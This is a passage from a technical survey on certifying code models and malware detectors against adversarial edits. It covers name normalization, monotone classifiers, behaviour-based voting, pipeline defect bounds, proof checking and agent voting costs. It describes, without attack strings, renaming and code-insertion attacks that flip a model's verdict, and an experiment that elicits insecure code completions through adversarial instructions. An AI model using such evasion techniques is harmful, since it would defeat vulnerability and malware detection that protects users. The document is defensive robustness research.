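With numbered placeholders, a function with 40 variables needs `VAR40`, which may rarely have appeared in the training data. Streams avoid this problem because a new stream uses the same weights as the others. Streams need more computation, though, because the seven-identifier function needs seven of them. Işık and Li tested their model on copying sequences and on two kinds of logic problem, and report better results than GPT-5.2 on one of them. They didn't test it on source code, where names also carry meaning that this design discards.

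### What a model loses without names

How much a model's performance drops when names are removed depends on the task and on which names are removed. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced different kinds of names with random strings and fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT separately on each version of the data. In code search, the model must find the function that matches a written description among 999 others. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct function ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. All figures are percentages.

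| Names replaced | Java search | Python search | Java clone detection, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 68.17 | 94.87 |
| Variables | 67.73 | 59.80 | 92.64 |
| Names in function definitions | 60.89 | 55.43 | 93.97 |
| Names in function calls | 69.84 | 65.61 | 94.72 |
| All three | 17.42 | 24.09 | 86.77 |

On Java search, the three separate losses add up to 12.6 points, but removing all three kinds of name costs 52.9. The model can apparently make up for one missing kind by using the others. A normalizer that replaces only variables would therefore give up much less accuracy, and it would still defeat attacks such as ALERT that edit nothing else. (The first row comes from GraphCodeBERT's original evaluation, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.)

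Placeholders may also reduce accuracy less than Wang and colleagues' random strings, because the model sees the same few placeholders throughout training. On *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for C and C++ code search, leading models' accuracy fell sharply with neutral names and even more with random ones.

Removing names can also prevent mistakes. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), language models had to recognize which algorithm a piece of code implements. When names were replaced with random ones, the share of correct matches the models found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but precision, the share of reported matches that are right, rose by 5 points for a GPT model, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral. One likely reason is that the models could no longer mistake a method for bubble sort just because it was called `sort`.

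Training alone doesn't seem to stop models from changing their answers when code is renamed or reordered. None of the prompts and fine-tuning methods tested in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) fully removed the effect of altered names.

Defect detection probably depends less on names than search does, judging by Li and colleagues' test of vulnerability detectors with placeholder names. Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, found that putting a normalizer in front of a vulnerability detector made the detector more resistant to identifier changes but less accurate overall. Part of such a loss can occur because a model trained on code with ordinary names has to classify code without them. Training the model on normalized code would remove this mismatch.

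Some bugs are visible only through names. If a function `copy` expects its destination first, the call `copy(src, dst)` is suspicious. Renaming it to `VAR1(VAR2, VAR3)` leaves the bug in place but removes the only evidence available to a detector without access to the definition of `copy`.

### Full coverage of renaming or a small radius for any edit

The table compares three certificates for the 100-token function. The last two rows give the best case, when the model's votes are unanimous.

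| Method | Renamings covered | Other edits covered | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all seven names | any number | none | 1 |
| Keep one name per copy and vote | up to 3 | none | 7 |
| Delete 90% of tokens at random and vote | only if the renamed names occur at most 6 times in total | any 6 token edits | 1,000 or more |

For renaming alone, converting programs to a canonical form is better than either kind of smoothing. It stops MHM and ALERT completely if the normalizer replaces every name they can change, but CODA and Strike can still rewrite loops and branches.

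Adding rules to a normalizer can widen the class of edits it covers. For example, it could delete variables that the program never uses, as compilers do, so that inserting `int unused = 0;` would not change the model's answer. It would miss dead code behind an always-false condition unless it could prove that the condition never holds.

Another option is to normalize the names first and then apply random deletion. Renaming would then use up none of the certified radius, so 90% deletion could cover any renaming together with up to six other token edits. Numbered placeholders are a problem because an extra variable near the start raises the number of every later one, and each renumbered token counts as an edit. If every name becomes `VAR` instead, inserting `int unused = 0;` takes only five edits and falls within the radius. But the model can then no longer tell variables apart, and it still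 receives only about ten of the function's tokens at a time.

### Malware detectors that ignore added content

For malware, a detector can cover unlimited additions without a canonical form, because attackers gain nothing from an addition that makes a malicious file look more suspicious. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, therefore use a monotone classifier, for which

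x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here x and x′ are lists of features, and x ≤ x′ means that no feature is lower in x′ than in x. If an attacker can only raise features, a file that the detector flags as malicious stays flagged.

It is hard to find features that an attacker can raise but not easily lower. For example, importing an extra library function is easy, but removing one that the malware uses is harder. A trusted signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the researchers set that feature to 1 when the signature is missing. They discarded features that are easy to change in both directions, such as network addresses, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

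The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false alarms, compared with 74.6% and 0.9% for an ordinary detector that used all the features. Flagging a file when either a monotone or an ordinary detector flagged it recovered most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Its monotone detector caught 56%, and additions to a file could not hide this malware.

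*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states the general rule that if none of the attacker's transformations can lower a feature, and the classifier is monotone in those features, then no sequence of transformations can turn a "malicious" verdict into "benign". It also shows that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form, but this is little help in building one, because the rewritten features may already contain the detector's verdict.

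Their experiments included EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows files. EMBER doesn't meet the condition because it includes the proportions of different bytes, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. Monotone boosted trees on EMBER resisted all the attacks for only 73.5% of malicious files, slightly fewer than ordinary boosted trees at 75.0%. With 40 hand-picked features, the monotone trees resisted every attack, but their AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, was 76.2%. Ordinary trees with the same 40 features resisted these particular attacks on 99.0% of files, one percentage point fewer, and had an AUC of 92.3%, 16 points higher.

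*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes MalSets, a newer detector for Android apps that reduces this drawback. It turns each feature of an app, such as a permission or a call to a system function, into a list of numbers and takes the maximum at each position. If an app's features are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the result is (0.9, 0.3). Adding a feature with the values (0.1, 0.6) changes the result to (0.9, 0.6), and no added feature can make either number smaller. The final layer has only non-negative weights, so adding features can't lower the malware score either.

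Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly through 2024. MalSets had an F1 score of 38.4. Monotone trees like those Incer and colleagues used scored 23.9, and a version of MalSets without the constraint on the final layer scored 48.1. The strongest attack, which inserts up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, evaded the unconstrained version in 96.5% of cases but never evaded MalSets. When the attacker altered every malicious app and the detectors kept learning from the results, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to between 30.3 and 36.7, depending on when the attacker stopped, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

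A monotone detector can't treat any feature as evidence that a file is benign. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one and some others, the detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. According to Herzog and colleagues, this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 features, but 3% when it uses every feature, which helps explain why MalSets does better than earlier monotone detectors.

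Attackers can still remove or disguise malicious features. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers resisted insertions better but were less robust to unrestricted attacks than networks trained against both insertions and deletions. Monotonicity also doesn't suit defect detection, because adding a length check can make a vulnerable function safe, and the detector must then lower its score.

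## Guarantees when the model writes code instead of labelling it

The certificates described so far cover models that choose among a few labels. Many code models write programs instead, so it is less clear what counts as an unchanged answer. Canonical forms still help when a model continues existing code, because renaming doesn't change the normalized input. But most requests for programs include English instructions, and no normalizer can reduce all wordings of a request to one text.

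Voting on the text of the output fails because many choices in writing a program don't affect what it does, such as variable names and the order of independent statements. With 20 such choices and two equally likely options for each, a model can write about a million programs that all behave alike. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain no two identical texts, so none could have the majority that a smoothing certificate needs.

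*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees for generated text. Stability means no output token changes, and validity means the output stays outside a set of harmful texts. The paper considers attackers who alter training data, but the distinction also applies to edited prompts. For programs, stability is stricter than most users need.

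### Voting on behaviour

The alternative is to group programs by what they do and choose among the groups. *Semantic Voting* (2026) runs each candidate program on a set of inputs and records the returned value, the type of error or a timeout after five seconds. Programs belong to the same group if their records agree on every input. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) returns a program from the largest group, or abstains if that group is too small.

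The groups depend on the test inputs. With too few inputs, programs that behave differently end up in the same group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) points out that under strict matching, valid solutions that differ on a single edge case count as different, so there may be no majority. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) found that test inputs from a model trained to tell candidate programs apart led to better choices among them than random inputs did.

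None of these methods certifies anything about edited prompts, but they could supply the votes for a method that does. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this approach for models that answer questions about images. It sorts the answers into fixed classes, such as harmful and harmless, or uses a second model to group answers with the same meaning, and then counts votes as usual. RS-Del's bound for random deletion would also work with groups of programs, because its proof requires only that identical shortened prompts have the same chance of producing each group. The test inputs would have to stay fixed, because if a model generated them from the edited prompt, the edit could change the groups as well as the programs.

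Random deletion gives smoothing a noise distribution for any sequence of words, although *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) considers such a distribution undefined for natural-language descriptions. The harder problem is that deletion leaves too little of a short request. With the nine-word request "return a sorted copy and leave the input unchanged" and a deletion rate of 80%, the model would write each program from fewer than two words on average, yet a certificate for one changed word requires more than 70% of the generated programs to behave alike.

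Code generation has the same limit as defect detection. Inserting the word "descending" into a sorting request changes which program is correct, so a generator that handles both versions properly has a certified radius of zero.

### Adding up the defects of a pipeline

*GenOS*, by Corrado Priami, analyses how much the probabilities of different outcomes can shift when one prompt replaces another. It treats a code-generation system as a chain of layers. The first turns a prompt into a contract, a precise statement of what the program must do. The second turns the contract into a program, and the third the program into observations such as test results. Each layer is a probability kernel, a rule K that assigns every input x a probability distribution K(x) over outputs.

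An observer determines which differences matter. One that records only return values treats a function that sorts a copy of a list as equivalent to one that sorts the list itself. An observer that also checks the original list afterwards puts them in different classes. For two distributions μ and ν, the distance between them is

d(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(E) − ν(E)|,

where the sum runs over all classes E. This is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any outcome that the observer can distinguish.

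The compatibility defect of a layer is the largest distance it can create between equivalent inputs:

def(K) = sup d(K(x), K(x′)) over all equivalent x and x′.

The supremum, written sup, is the least upper bound, which here amounts to the worst case. If d₀ is the distance between the two starting distributions, the distance at the end of a chain of n layers is at most

d₀ + def(K₁) + … + def(Kₙ).

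This follows from running the original and edited prompts side by side and pairing their outcomes so that as many pairs as possible fall in the same class. At each layer, a matched pair separates with probability at most def(K). In the worst case, separated pairs never match again, so these probabilities add up. For example, if two equivalent prompts start at distance 0 and pass through layers with defects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, their outcomes separate with probability at most 0.08. If the original prompt leads to an accepted program 60% of the time, the edited one therefore does so between 52% and 68% of the time.

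Priami tested the theory on insertion sort, using six small Python programs, some of them deliberately wrong. He ran each on all 121 lists of up to four elements drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Three equivalent prompts each led to an accepted program with probability 0.60. A fourth prompt had a 5% chance of being read as a request to sort the original list. Its distance from the first prompt shrank from 0.05 after the contract layer to 0.0275 after the program layer and 0.005 after the check. In another 20,000 trials with random kernels, every result stayed within the predicted bounds.

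These tests check the mathematics and its implementation. They used no language model, and Priami chose the probabilities himself. *GenOS* includes a protocol for testing real models, but no results from it.

### What 9,000 samples establish

For a real model, the distances have to come from repeated sampling. *GenOS* gives a sufficient number of samples per input:

N ≥ m²/(2τ²) · log(4mM/δ).

Here m is the number of behaviour classes, M the number of input pairs tested, τ the permitted error in each distance and δ the chance that any of the M estimates misses by more than τ. The logarithm is natural. With two classes (accepted or rejected), an error of 0.05, 100 pairs and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

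4/0.005 · log(80,000) = 800 · 11.29,

or about 9,000 samples per input. If the 100 pairs contain 200 different prompts, the test takes 1.8 million samples. With five classes, as in the insertion-sort example, the formula asks for about 61,000 per input. A standard inequality for the total error of an estimated distribution would reduce that to about 11,000, so the growth with m² is partly a weakness of the proof. Halving τ, however, quadruples the number of samples either way.

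The result applies only to the 100 pairs tested, while the defect is a supremum over all equivalent inputs. A request with 20 words and three interchangeable choices for each has about 3.5 billion versions. A test of 100 random pairs can easily miss the worst case, as can an attack that tries names at random. *GenOS* proposes to use the measured values, with a margin for sampling error, in the sum of defects. That sum is a valid bound only if the tested pairs include the worst case at every layer.

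For two particular prompts, a developer can avoid the problem more simply by running the whole pipeline on both and comparing the final results, which requires no assumption about the layers in between. The sum is more useful where someone can prove a layer's defect instead of estimating it. For example, a correct normalizer has a defect of zero for the renamings it covers.

### A correct program or an unchanged one

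A proof checker provides a different kind of guarantee. Suppose a system releases a program only if a checker accepts a proof that the program meets a fixed specification. If the checker is sound (it never accepts a false claim), every released program meets the specification, whatever the prompt. The guarantee also covers every input the program may later receive. *P³* (2026) contrasts this with testing, since correctness has to hold for all admissible inputs, not just a finite set of examples.

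*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) states that a language model has zero chance of producing an accepted proof of a false claim and a chance p of producing one for a true claim, where p depends on the claim and the model. An attacker who edits the prompt may reduce p to zero, leaving the user with no program, but cannot get an incorrect program accepted.

Correctness and robustness are independent. A model that writes the same faulty sorting function for every wording of a request is perfectly robust, but its code is wrong. A system with a sound checker delivers only correct programs, but it can still lack robustness, for example by delivering a program on 90% of attempts with one wording and 10% with another.

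Ordinary tests don't give the same protection, because a faulty program can pass them. *GenOS* allows for an imperfect checker by adding a bound on the probability that the checker accepts a faulty program. This probability depends on which faulty programs the model tends to write, so a bound measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

Language models can already write substantial proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of a compiler correct for source programs that terminate. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models wrote programs together with their proofs, succeeding on 82.2% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The benchmark tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models of that time, so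 current models probably do better.

The remaining weak point is the specification. If a model derives it from the prompt, editing the prompt can change the specification, and the checker will then accept code that correctly solves the wrong problem. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) addresses this by writing the specification in a formal language close to English, so that the user can confirm it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved the code correct in 83% of cases where it was correct, and identified incorrect code in 92% of cases.

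### Bounds on a generator's output

Other methods bound the probability of a bad output without a proof for each program. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single prompt by exploring the model's possible responses as a tree. At every step, the tool takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of each next token. It checks completed responses against a fixed rule. If responses with a total probability of 0.55 have passed and 0.25 have failed, the true probability of passing lies between 0.55 and 0.75, because the remaining 0.20 could still pass or fail. The bounds hold with certainty and narrow as the search continues.

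One of their experiments measured how often five open-weight models complete C and C++ code insecurely. Each of the 300 prompts combined a piece of code with an adversarial instruction, and completions had at most 32 tokens. A completion counted as insecure if it matched a rule in an existing detector, so the bounds don't cover flaws that the rules miss. Depending on the model, the tool proved that 97 to 155 prompts led to insecure code with probability above 10%. It proved that 19 to 59 prompts stayed at or below that level, and left 120 to 161 undecided.

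These bounds do not apply to an edited version of the prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them to a distribution of prompts by drawing a random sample, so their results describe typical prompts rather than the worst one. With 95% confidence, at least 27% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A bound for every prompt in a small perturbation set is possible in principle. The tool took under 25 minutes to check the 300 prompts in batches of 32, or about five seconds per prompt. At that speed, checking the roughly 7,000 single renamings of the 100-token function would take about ten hours. This would certify identifier distance 1 if the tool returned "safe" for all of them. That seems unlikely for most code, because the tool left at least 40% of prompts undecided in the experiment. The search also grows quickly with the length of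 the response, so checking completions as long as a whole function may be infeasible.

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) gives a lower bound on a model's error rate. The method samples two programs for the same task and runs both on a random input. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, so the error rate is at least half the probability of disagreement. With ten programs per task, this detected about two thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, without false alarms. It can't show that a model is reliable, because programs that all make the same mistake give the same outputs.

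*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) concerns prediction sets, which are collections of candidate programs with a statistical guarantee of containing a correct one. The guarantee applies to tasks like those used for calibration. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) bound the probability, even under attack, that a model leaves its intended subject. A model that stays on the subject of programming can still write incorrect code.

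| Source of the guarantee | What it limits | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| *GenOS*, with sampling | shift in the probability of observed outcomes | the pairs tested |
| *GenOS*, with proved defects | shift in the probability of observed outcomes | all equivalent inputs |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | probability of breaking a rule | one prompt, or typical prompts from a distribution |
| Valentin and colleagues | error rate, from below only | one task description |
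| Emde and colleagues | probability of leaving the domain | adversarial prompts |
| Sound proof checker | incorrect programs released | every prompt, for a fixed specification |

### The price of voting for an agent

Voting is expensive with coding agents because a single vote may take dozens of model calls. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that require coordinated changes to several repositories. The next table multiplies the agents' average costs per run by three sample sizes: the 100 votes ENBECOME uses, 1,000 votes, and the 9,000 from the formula above.

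| Model | Steps per run | Cost of 1 run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 9,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.9 | $0.35 | $35 | $350 | $3,150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.2 | $0.52 | $52 | $520 | $4,700 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 152.7 | $0.29 | $29 | $290 | $2,600 |

Testing 200 prompts with 9,000 runs each would cost about $630,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol, for a single task. Simpler tasks need fewer steps. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted an average of 7.2 tool calls for solved tasks and 12.95 for unsolved ones. By contrast, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) allows agents a median of 16 hours per task, so 1,000 runs could take up to 16,000 hours of agent time. Costs are also hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that one run can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

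Stopping early saves some of these calls. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a rule for ending a vote as soon as the remaining calls can't change the winner. In a unanimous vote with a budget of 1,000, that happens after 501 calls. But a certificate also needs a lower bound on the winner's share, and that bound is weaker with fewer votes.

Voting on each step instead of each run can be much cheaper. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. At every move, their system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead. If each answer is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to one alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

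1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose a task has 33 steps and each call gets its step right with probability p = 0.9. Voting on each step until one answer leads by three votes gives a 95% chance of getting every step right and takes about 120 calls. Voting on complete 33-step runs, and counting only exact matches, would take about 2,300 calls. Step-by-step voting suits programming less well than the puzzle, because an agent usually has several good next steps and the system would have to recognize them as equivalent.

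Step-by-step voting makes an agent more reliable on one input, but it doesn't certify robustness. All the votes come from the same prompt, so if an edit changes the model's most likely action, adding votes makes the changed action more likely to win.

A smoothing certificate would require votes on randomly altered inputs at every step. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol read an average of about 29,500 tokens per step. Deleting 95% of them would leave about 1,500 scattered tokens and give a radius of at most 13. The agents Bai and colleagues studied also carry their full history into each step, and the most expensive runs open the same files repeatedly. If an agent has opened a file three times, a five-token edit to that file changes 15 tokens of its input, which is outside the radius.

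The defects in *GenOS* also add up over the steps. To keep the total below 0.1 over 33 steps, each step's defect has to be about 0.003 or less. Measuring distances to that precision with two behaviour classes and 100 pairs would take about 2.5 million samples per input at each step.

By comparison, a model working with a sound checker needs to write only one program that the checker accepts. *GenOS* proves that if each attempt is accepted with probability at least p, whatever happened in earlier attempts, then n attempts all fail with probability at most (1 − p)^n. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58% of the tasks in *CrossSWE*. If every attempt had a 58% chance of success and a sound checker existed for each task, the agent would need 1.7 attempts per task on average, costing about $0.60. In practice, failures concentrate on the harder tasks, where further attempts may never succeed, and few repositories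 have a formal specification to check against.
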